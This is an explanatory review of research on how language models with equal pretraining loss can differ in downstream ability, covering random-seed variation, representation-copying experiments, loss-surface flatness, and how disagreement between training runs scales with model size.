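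Yang and Park also compared models at almost exactly the same loss. For 266 runs, they found the checkpoint where held-out loss first reached 0.960 ± 0.005 and fine-tuned from there for half the usual time. The scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. They correlated at 0.84 with the same runs' scores after full pretraining, so the ranking was largely in place by this checkpoint. But the runs took between 230,000 and 656,000 steps to reach the target loss, and the faster ones generalized somewhat better.

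A probe of the pretrained models, similar to the classifiers that van der Wal and colleagues trained on activations, was more informative than the loss. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model the new angle questions without fine-tuning, recorded its activations at the equals sign, and fitted a linear probe to predict the angle, using only questions about a single group. The 27 runs with the best probe results included seven of the 15 good runs, while the 27 with the lowest loss included two. However, the other 20 runs the probe selected were not good, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear. Summaries of the representation's geometry, such as how well a linear map fitted to one group's positions worked for the other group, predicted almost nothing.

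### A good run depends on the combination

To test whether some initializations or data orders led to better results regardless of what they were paired with, Yang and Park took ten of the runs and combined each initialization with every data order. This required 90 new pretraining runs.

A run's original score barely correlated with how well its initialization did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initializations (0.02). The best of the ten runs scored about 0.41, but its initialization averaged 0.15 with other data orders and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initializations, both below the threshold for generalization. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than the two runs it drew from, which scored 0.30 and 0.25.

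Yang and Park conclude that a good run depends on the combination of initialization and data order. Dodge and colleagues also found that combinations mattered most in fine-tuning, although some of their initializations were better on average. But the grid has only one run for each combination, so it can't show whether a successful combination would succeed again. It might not if small rounding differences can also turn a good run into a poor one. The grid rules out a large, consistent advantage for particular initializations or data orders, but it would take repeated runs of the same combination to tell whether success depends on the specific pairing or can be changed by any small disturbance.

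### Supplying the true map

These results do not show what the good runs have that the others lack. Yang and Park proposed that the difference is in how the runs represent the cities, and tested this by changing the representation directly.

They first gave models the correct map throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear function turned each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the model's activations at the last token of the city's code, at every layer after the first. The average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

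Supplying coordinates also gives each city a clear, constant label, which might help even if the map is wrong. To test this, Yang and Park shuffled the coordinates, so each city still had its own fixed pair of numbers but the map was wrong. These models learned the familiar questions but scored only 0.17 on the mixed ones, so the gain came from the geometry. When they removed the coordinates from the successful models at test time, performance fell to chance or below. The training setup differed somewhat from that of the 278 runs, so these scores are comparable only with one another. The experiment shows that a correct map is sufficient for generalization, but not that natural differences between runs come from better and worse maps.

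### Copying a representation or only the outputs

The next experiment addressed those natural differences. Yang and Park took one of the three best runs as a teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They continued each recipient's training on ordinary pretraining text while penalizing the difference between its activations and the teacher's at the fifth of the six layers:

penalty = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

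Here h₅ is the fifth-layer activations for an input x. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task while keeping this penalty. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match only the teacher's next-token probabilities.

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying the outputs with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
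| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Copying the teacher's outputs raised how often a recipient's most probable next token matched the teacher's from 81% to 83% for one recipient and 84% for the other, but it did not improve generalization. Evidently, two models can give nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text and still differ in the abilities they can gain from further training. The comparison between copying outputs and copying activations isn't perfectly even, because 128 activations per token carry more detailed information than the probabilities of the 73 tokens in the vocabulary.

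Other controls ruled out extra training as the cause. The same amount of additional pretraining without a teacher left recipient A at 0.10, and holding a recipient close to its own original representation also didn't help. The teacher's influence had to continue during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park copied the representation first and then fine-tuned normally, recipient A reached 0.20 but then fell back to 0.13, and recipient B reached only 0.10.

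The method even worked on a model whose pretraining text had never linked the two groups of cities, raising its score from 0.080 to 0.320. Adding the missing statements after pretraining had failed to do this in all 25 attempts.

What the teacher passes on is less clear. Yang and Park used 274 different runs as teachers for one poorly performing recipient, and all of them raised its score. The gains correlated (0.70) with how well the teacher generalized when fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to its own representation. They did not follow the teacher's ordinary score; in a smaller test with 29 teachers, the correlation between the two was −0.21.

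Yang and Park attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change a representation for better or worse. When they penalized such changes in all 278 runs, many poor runs could no longer learn even the familiar questions, and accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This accuracy also became a much better predictor of generalization, so a developer could use it to identify promising runs without having any mixed questions to test them on.

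### The same experiment with Pythia

Yang and Park tested whether the copying result holds for models trained on ordinary text, using the ten public Pythia runs at 160 million parameters and the ten at 410 million. They fine-tuned these models on text stating which invented city each of 400 invented people lived in and which invented country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the text also included questions asking for the person's country, which required combining the two facts. They then tested the models on the same question about the other 160 people, where guessing scores 0.05.

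After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32 and the ten larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54. The larger models include the two runs with loss spikes, so some of their range may come from unstable training.

The weakest 160-million-parameter model averaged 0.222 over four fine-tuning seeds. Holding layer 10 of 12 close to its original state, as a control, raised the average to 0.256. Pulling that layer towards a stronger run's representation instead raised it to 0.403. Pulling layer 2 towards the stronger run's representation gave no benefit beyond the control.

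Yang and Park used two teachers and two recipients at 410 million parameters. Copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one recipient's score from 0.278 to 0.47–0.56 and the other's from 0.370 to 0.48–0.55. At layer 16, the teacher added little. In an earlier trial with shallower layers and stronger penalties, copying never beat the control, so the method needs suitable settings. Copying outputs again helped little, even though the recipients came to match the teacher on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

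One of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, the bottom of the range. The researchers chose it because it did well when they penalized changes to its representation. As in the synthetic world, a run's score after ordinary fine-tuning was a poor guide to what its representation could support.

### How far the synthetic world resembles ordinary text

The city experiments show that transformers with closely matched losses can differ greatly in what they learn from later training, and that changing the representation can change the outcome. They can't show how often this happens in large language models, and the 5.4% share of good runs is specific to this task and model size. Every statement about the cities follows from two coordinates per city, so there is one correct map. Ordinary text has no such simple structure, and it connects most common concepts in many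 different ways, which may make runs less likely to form different representations.

Allen-Zhu argues for using synthetic tasks in research because they can isolate a single skill that an average loss would hide. In preliminary results from models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, several differences between architectures that first appeared in synthetic tasks also appeared with ordinary text. These results are encouraging for using synthetic tasks to compare architectures, but they are not evidence about differences between random seeds.

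Allen-Zhu also suggests that gaps in the training data could be a source of randomness in ordinary pretraining. If the data contain one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones, a model may learn the three-step problems only after long training and at an unpredictable time. Such gaps would make some abilities depend heavily on the random seed while leaving others stable.

The Pythia experiment comes closer to real language models, but it used an invented set of facts and models of at most 410 million parameters. It also tested the natural variation between runs less thoroughly than the effect of copying a representation, with only ten models of each size to measure that variation. Yang and Park say they don't know whether the results hold for larger pretraining runs, and they have not identified what property makes a representation good.

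## Comparing different models at the same loss

The experiments described so far mostly compared training runs that used the same recipe. Other researchers have compared models that reach the same loss with different architectures, sizes, optimizers or training data. If loss determines ability, these models should be equally capable despite those differences.

### The case that loss determines ability

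A model lowers its loss by predicting text better, and that often requires knowing facts or following an argument. Two models that predict the same text equally well might therefore have learned much the same things.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead carry a running summary of the text from token to token. They also varied the training data, tokenizer, model size, context length and optimizer settings, and added public models trained by others.

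For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on multiple-choice tests. The test loss covers only the correct answer, so it is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The two losses followed a curve:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^c + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on the text and the test, respectively, and K and c are fitted constants. With the training data fixed, checkpoints lay close to the same curve across model sizes, seeds and stages of training.

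Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how far each change moved the curve by calculating the area between the fitted curves over a loss range of 2 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between tokenizers. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22, or an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte, while changing the architecture gave an area of 0.02, or an average gap of 0.01. The tokenizer, model size, context length and optimizer settings had effects as small as the architecture's. They conclude that models with similar losses on the same training data will perform similarly on many tests.

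Lourie and colleagues claim that "models of the same perplexity obtain the same capabilities" as long as the training data stay the same, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. Equal perplexity means equal loss. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that models fall along "a single (possibly noisy) curve" and that those with the same loss have a similar distribution of capabilities. The curve differs between tasks, and ability does not always rise as loss falls.

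If loss fixes a capability, as in the first version, two models with equal loss must have it to the same degree. If loss fixes only the capability's distribution across models, as in the second, two models with equal loss can differ widely in it, as long as models of both kinds are spread over the same range. The differences between seeds described earlier contradict the first version but not the second.

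In their own test, Lourie and colleagues compared hundreds of hyperparameter settings at three model sizes, up to 134 million parameters. They kept the random seeds fixed, so the scatter in their results does not measure how much a single recipe varies from run to run.

### How closely individual models match

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also published the losses of individual models. The table shows the losses (lower is better) of three models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general web collection.

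| Measured on | Mamba, trained on FineWeb-Edu | Llama, trained on FineWeb-Edu | Llama, trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu text | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average of five text collections | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 5.27 | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.06 | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag | 3.01 | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| MMLU | 2.14 | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| PIQA | 3.94 | 3.96 | 3.76 |
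| Average of the five tests | 3.88 | 4.04 | 4.78 |

The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on that text and almost the same loss on HellaSwag and PIQA. On ARC-Easy, Mamba's loss was 0.46 nats lower, which means it gave correct answers about 1.6 times the probability that the other model did. Mamba had a similar lead on ARC-Easy in a smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu, but not consistently in pairs trained on other data. Each model in these comparisons was trained only once, so some of the gaps may come from the random seed.

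A larger difference in architecture can also weaken the link between loss and downstream performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide 64-layer transformer with a narrow 256-layer one, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models had at most 24 layers, so their finding about architecture may not extend to networks this deep.

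### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with equal loss but different abilities. They used artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. In one data set of sentences generated by a random grammar, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 3.196. Models that come close to that limit have nearly equal losses, and further gains on downstream tasks can't come from better prediction.

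As with BERT, most of the models learned to fill in hidden words. The downstream tasks for the grammar data asked for the grammatical category at a particular place in a sentence's structure. Liu and colleagues usually left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. They found three ways to change downstream accuracy while the loss stayed almost the same:

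- **Longer training:** accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off.
- **Larger models:** increasing the size raised accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar data, and by 4.5 and 2.0 points on two other kinds of generated text.
- **A different training objective:** they trained one model with an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful for other tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model, but its accuracy was 83.1% instead of 89.9% on one task and 42.3% instead of 49.2% on another.

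They also considered an imaginary model whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities for its words. This model would have the lowest possible loss, but a classifier trained on those probabilities scored only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a representation that is useful for other tasks. Yang and Park's later experiments with copied outputs, described above, support the same conclusion.

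The third method shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Developers don't normally try to make a model's representations less useful. Large language models are also not known to be near the lowest possible loss on real text. A larger model would normally have a lower loss there too.

### Flat and steep regions of the loss surface

Liu and colleagues proposed that the better models lie in flatter regions of the loss surface. Suppose we change every weight by a small random amount. In a flat region the loss hardly rises, while in a steep one it rises quickly. If the changes are independent and each has variance σ², the expected rise near a minimum is approximately

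½ × σ² × Tr(H)

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvature in the direction of each weight, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

Training can favour flat minima because each step uses a small batch of text, which gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. Text is never fully predictable, so this noise continues even at the lowest possible loss and keeps the weights moving. Liu and colleagues proved that, for plain gradient descent on small batches with a very small learning rate, the weights then drift towards flatter minima while the loss stays near its minimum.

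To explain why a flat minimum might be more useful, Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket. One solution counts opening and closing brackets with two neurons. Another combines many random features whose contributions largely cancel. Both predict the missing bracket perfectly, but the second solution lies in a steeper region of the loss because small changes to the weights upset the cancellation. They proved that the flattest solution also works on a new task, counting the surplus of one kind of bracket in arbitrary strings.

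Their measurements fit this account. On a third task with the grammar data, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately damaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As they increased the model size, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But these comparisons also changed the model size or training objective, either of which could have affected flatness and accuracy separately.

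### Flatness in larger language models

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge tested flatness on models closer to those in current use. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for four commercial tasks with various learning rates and batch sizes, training either all the weights or only an adapter. This gave 224 models. A separate language model graded their answers using rules developed with the customers.

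Within each of the four combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, models with lower loss tended to give better answers. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always came with a better score. Flatness predicted answer quality less well, and in one combination the steeper models tended to do better. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that flatness did not reliably rank models with the same loss.

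They then compared pairs of models whose losses differed by less than 0.01 nats. The flatter model scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the combination. The strongest result was 17 of 22 pairs, with a reported p-value of about 0.008. But those 22 pairs came from only 32 models, so some models must appear in more than one pair, which violates a simple test's assumption that the pairs are independent.

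O'Neill and colleagues note that their main result does not refute Liu and colleagues, whose claim concerned pretraining loss and transfer to other tasks. They therefore tested how well the fine-tuned models still followed general instructions. For each of the four tasks, they compared a model trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, with one trained with a newer optimizer called Muon. In all four comparisons, the Muon model was flatter and followed instructions better. This supports a link between flatness and general ability, but the evidence comes from only eight models, and Muon may have improved instruction following in some other way.

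Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept it constant instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 nats higher than the best alternative, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.071 nats higher and the gain was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter minima. Another possibility is that some of the extra loss comes from the weights still moving around at a high learning rate, and that fine-tuning removes it.

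*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when only the weight decay in pretraining changes. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after fine-tuning, but some with similar losses performed differently, and sometimes the model with the higher loss did better.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, proposed a different cause. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over many sources, such as mathematics, code and ordinary prose. The final weights may be close to the best weights for every source, or they may be a compromise that is far from all of them. For a new task, Chen and colleagues write the loss as

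loss on the task = lowest loss nearby + ½ × distance² × curvature

Distance here means how far the model's weights are from the nearest minimum for a given task. Flatter minima have lower curvature, but a shorter distance also helps. The Nexus optimizer is designed to shorten this distance by favouring steps that reduce the loss on several data sources at once. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but raised accuracy by 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4% on HumanEval.

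If the result holds up, the optimizer can matter even when the data and the loss are the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only conventional optimizer settings, and they acknowledged that a substantially different method might change the curve.

### Equal loss with different training data

Models with the same loss differ much more clearly on tests when they were trained on different data. In the table above, the two Llama models have the same average loss on the five text collections, 3.58, but average test losses of 4.04 and 4.78. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better on the science tests and MMLU, while the one trained on C4 was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. MMLU accounts for more than 80% of the gap between the average test losses, and the answer format may again explain part of the MMLU difference.

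In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in accuracy among public models. Models with the same average loss on a set of benchmark texts could have quite different scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. These models differed in architecture and post-training as well as data, so the data may not explain all of the difference. In a more controlled experiment, Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different proportions of the same sources. With equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, though this experiment did not match their losses.

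O'Neill and colleagues found a similar mismatch before fine-tuning. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the text better than Qwen models of about the same size but scored lower on the task itself.

Because an average loss can hide a skill that few tokens require, Ge and colleagues trained a scoring model to give each token a weight, so that the weighted loss would predict benchmark scores:

weighted loss = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

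Here wᵢ is the weight of token i and N is the number of characters in the text. For larger models that were not used to fit the weights, the typical error in predicting MMLU scores fell from about 15 points with the ordinary average to about 4 with the weighted one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 24 points to 5. The weights made the prediction slightly worse on only one of six benchmarks, HellaSwag. However, fitting the weights required benchmark scores from many other models, so the method can't reveal an ability that nobody has tested.

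### Why the results are compatible

The studies seem to disagree partly because they matched models in different ways and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What was equal or similar | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | loss on text, same training data | loss on correct answers, mostly averaged over tests | nearly identical curves |
| Lourie and colleagues | pretraining loss, same training data | accuracy on several tasks | a common trend |
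| Liu and colleagues | pretraining loss near its minimum | accuracy on single tasks after further training | differences of about 2 to 7 points |
| Chen and colleagues | pretraining loss, same training data | accuracy on single benchmarks | gains of up to 15% |
| Ge and colleagues | loss on benchmark texts, different training data | accuracy on single benchmarks | large differences |
| O'Neill and colleagues | fine-tuning loss | graded answers on single tasks | little or no benefit from flatness |

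Test loss and accuracy can diverge because the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, not on how the model divides the rest among the wrong answers. Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 30%. Their test loss is the same, but the first gives every wrong answer less than 30% and answers correctly, while the second gives one wrong answer 35% and gets the question wrong. On ARC-Challenge, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models followed a smooth loss curve, but their accuracy never rose above chance.

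Averages also hide differences on single tasks, and the distance between two fitted curves doesn't show how widely models scatter around each curve. The table gives percentage scores for six invented models, two at each of three losses.

| Model | Loss | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 36 | 38 | 37 | 49 | 40 |
| B | 3.0 | 43 | 44 | 42 | 31 | 40 |
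| C | 2.8 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| D | 2.8 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 50 |
| E | 2.6 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 70 | 60 |
| F | 2.6 | 63 | 64 | 63 | 50 | 60 |

The average rises by exactly 10 points for each drop of 0.2 nats, so it can be predicted perfectly from the loss. The best-fitting line for task 4 has the same slope, but every model's score is 9 or 10 points away from it, and the loss accounts for only 43% of the variance. Model A has one of the two highest losses, yet it scores higher than model C on task 4 and nearly as high as model F. Smaller differences in the opposite direction on the other three tasks cancel these differences in the average, though real scores would not cancel so exactly.

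Scatter matters most when the gap in loss is small. With the slope in this example, a gap of 0.017 nats would change the expected score by less than one point. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a gap of that size between two models with 130 million parameters, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. The Muon model did better on four tasks and the AdamW model on three, and their averages differed by 0.3 points.

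*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a 150-million-parameter baseline with seven models trained on altered versions of the same text. Even in these small models, lower loss generally went with higher average accuracy, and all seven beat the baseline. But the order of their losses did not match the order of their scores, and single benchmarks were too noisy to rank the methods.

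## Whether the differences shrink as models grow

Most of the large differences described so far come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Developers now train much larger models, which might differ less. One theoretical reason to expect this is that a model that predicted text perfectly would give every possible next token its true probability, and there is only one such set of probabilities. Models very close to this ideal must therefore be close to one another. Real models are still some distance from it, so we need to know how fast they approach one another as they grow, and on which tokens and tasks.

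### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far apart two models are by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], summed over every possible next token x

Here p and q are the probabilities that two models with different seeds give for the next token after the same text. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 80% and 20% while the other gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.33 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found four phases of training.

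| Training steps (approximate) | Agreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | beginning to depend on context |
| 2,000 onwards | slowly recovers, mainly in larger models | increasingly accurate use of context |

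The models' loss kept falling during the third phase, so they became better predictors while becoming less alike. At step 256, they had all learned roughly the same word frequencies, and each then started to use context in its own way. The fourth phase began at about the time induction heads formed. These heads may help the models settle on similar predictions, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

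In the fourth phase, larger models grew more similar to one another faster than smaller ones did. The smallest models barely grew more similar and finished about as far apart as they had started. That distance was fairly small, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token.

By the end of training, the models agreed less on rare tokens than they had at initialization, and more on frequent tokens and function words. Even the 410-million-parameter models agreed no more on nouns at the end than at the start. The improvement with size is therefore an average over tokens that behave very differently.

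The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at 410 million parameters, and four of the ten pairs at that size involve it. Its instability probably makes the largest models look less alike than stable runs would, so differences may shrink with size somewhat more than the results suggest.

### Errors that differ and errors that all runs share

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended the question to larger models. They started from the reducible loss, which is the part of a model's loss above E, the loss of an ideal predictor. Pooling several models' predictions cancels some of the mistakes that differ between them, but not the mistakes they share. This divides the average reducible loss into two parts:

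L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

L̄ is the models' average loss and L(pool) is the loss of their pooled prediction. The first bracket is the same measure of disagreement as in their branching experiments. They call it the visible part because comparing the models reveals it. The second bracket is the invisible part, or shared error. It includes whatever the models are too small to learn and anything they all miss because of their common data or training method.

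To pool the models, they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For the two models in the example above, this gives 62% and 38%, and the disagreement is 0.09 nats. A small group understates the disagreement among all possible runs, so they multiplied the measured disagreement by S/(S − 1) for a group of S models.

Their largest models with different seeds come from Delphi, an open family from the Marin project, which has three runs at each of 11 sizes. Between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, the average loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446 nats per byte and the pooled loss from 0.644 to 0.435. The disagreement, after the correction, fell 48%, from 0.031 to 0.016. With E estimated at 0.317, the shared error fell 64%, from 0.317 to 0.113.

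### How fast each part falls

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each part:

disagreement = c × N^(−γ)  and  shared error = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c, A, γ and α are fitted constants. The last two columns of the table give the reduction these exponents imply for a model ten times as large.

| Family | Sizes in the fit | γ | α | Less disagreement | Less shared error |
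|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 410M | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76M to 1.3B | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191M to 1.3B | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5B to 15B | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 0.9M to 170M | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

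DataDecide is an open set of models trained on different text collections, including C4 and Dolma. For the C4 models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by about 31% (10^(−0.162) = 0.69) and shared error by about 42% (10^(−0.240) = 0.58). If disagreement made up 11% of the reducible loss before the increase, it would make up about 13% afterwards. At this rate, models would need about 72 times as many parameters to halve their disagreement.

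Each Qwen pair combines a model from one generation with a similar-sized model from the next, so the two differ in training data and procedure and are not repeated runs. The Delphi models are repeated runs, but their training text grew from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens across the family, so their exponents do not isolate the effect of parameter count. The amount of text may not matter much here, since longer training hardly changed the disagreement between the character-level models after an early period.

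Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report two values of γ for Pythia. The value of 0.200 comes from only three model sizes, because the fit for shared error leaves out the two smallest models. A fit to all five sizes gives 0.138, which implies a 27% reduction for a tenfold increase in size. Both fits exclude runs with unusually high losses, and including those runs raises the five-size estimate to 0.169.

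A separate pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters provides a rough test of these fits. Extended to that size, the five-size fit predicts a disagreement of 0.021 nats per byte, and the three-size fit predicts 0.017. The measured value was 0.024. This doesn't support the faster decline, but it doesn't refute either fit, because there are only two models and they were trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed.

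Estimates of the shared error also depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte plausible. The upper limit is the lowest loss any of their tested models achieved on the same text. Throughout this range, disagreement makes up a growing share of reducible loss as models get larger. In the public families, that trend would reverse only if E were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. The decline in disagreement itself does not depend on E.

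Their results also suggest why disagreement falls slowly. They used another model's uncertainty to sort tokens into six groups by difficulty, and kept the groups the same for every Pythia size. Disagreement fell faster on easy tokens than on hard ones, so hard tokens accounted for a growing share of what remained. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialized text, such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs. It still fell on this text as models grew, but at different rates.

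### Answers to individual questions

In an older experiment, size affected the models' answers much less. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. The table shows how often two models gave different answers on MNLI, the test of whether one sentence implies another.

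| BERT size | Layers | Same pretraining run, different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.2 points |
| Small | 4, but wider | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| Medium | 8 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| Base | 12 | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.2 |
| Large | 24 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.2 |

Accuracy rose by about 10 points from Mini to Large, but disagreement between pretraining runs fell by only 0.6 points. The gap between the two disagreement columns, which roughly measures how much disagreement pretraining adds, shrank from 3.5 points to 1.5. The larger pretrained models may therefore have become more alike, while fine-tuning added variation that nearly offset the increase in similarity.

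Zhong and colleagues also used the 50 fine-tuned models of each size to estimate how likely a model of that size was to answer each question correctly. Large was less likely than Mini to be correct on at least 4% of the questions. Some of these questions had wrong or doubtful labels, but others were labelled correctly. A larger model can therefore be less reliable on particular questions, even when results are averaged over seeds.

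These results don't contradict the power laws. Zhong and colleagues counted changes in the chosen answer after fine-tuning, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of ordinary text. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can change which one is chosen. The BERT models are also much smaller than the largest Delphi models, and the decline might be easier to see over a wider range of sizes.

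### Why a rare skill can still vary

Average disagreement has the same weakness as average loss, because a rare skill barely affects either. Suppose half the runs acquire the skill from the earlier example, which matters for one token in 100,000. On those tokens, runs with the skill give the right answer a probability of 90%, and the others give it 12%. The disagreement there is about 0.47 nats by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measure, but this adds only 0.0000047 nats to the average over all tokens.

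The total disagreement between the largest DataDecide models trained on C4 was about 0.1 nats per token, or roughly 20,000 times as much. If a tenfold increase in model size reduced this total by 31%, the average would look the same whether half the runs still lacked the skill or all of them had acquired it, so only a test of that skill could distinguish the two cases.

Differences between runs in any one skill may well disappear as models grow. The larger Pythia models acquired several simple skills more often than the smaller ones, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the probability of success often rises gradually with size. But larger models also begin to acquire harder skills, and runs can differ in those.

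The table illustrates this with three invented skills. For each, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise tenfold whenever the model grows tenfold.

| Parameters | Easy skill | Harder skill | Hardest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
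| 1 trillion | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

Runs differ most in a skill when each run has a 50% chance of acquiring it. At 100 million parameters the easiest skill varies most, at 10 billion the next hardest does, and at 1 trillion the hardest does. As models grow, they become certain to acquire one skill after another, but at any size there can be some skill that only about half of runs acquire.

How much this matters depends on how quickly p rises and how many skills are near their thresholds at a given size. If p rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over a small increase in size, only a few skills will be uncertain in any one model. Nobody has measured this for a broad set of abilities in large models.

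In some small-scale experiments, larger models varied more. In Zhao and colleagues' question-formation experiment, the six-layer models split between the two rules more sharply than the three-layer ones. In Yang and Park's test with invented people, the range of scores was about twice as wide for the larger Pythia models as for the smaller ones, though the two unstable runs may explain part of that.

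Scores on narrow tests can also vary among larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the 8-point range on one kind of grammar was among models with 3 billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models varied little on most benchmarks, but they were all the same size, so they can't show whether differences shrink as models grow.

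### The largest repeated runs

Agrusa and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model three times. It appears to be the largest model with published results from repeated pretraining. Its scores had smaller relative ranges than those of their 8-billion-parameter model, but three runs per size are too few to establish whether the spread really changed.

The largest models compared across seeds for disagreement over next-token probabilities are the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi runs. Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* lists several seeds at the suite's highest computing budgets, which extend to a 25-billion-parameter model, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not include repeated runs of that model. They did compare two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, but these share their early training, which reduces disagreement, so they can't substitute for independent runs.

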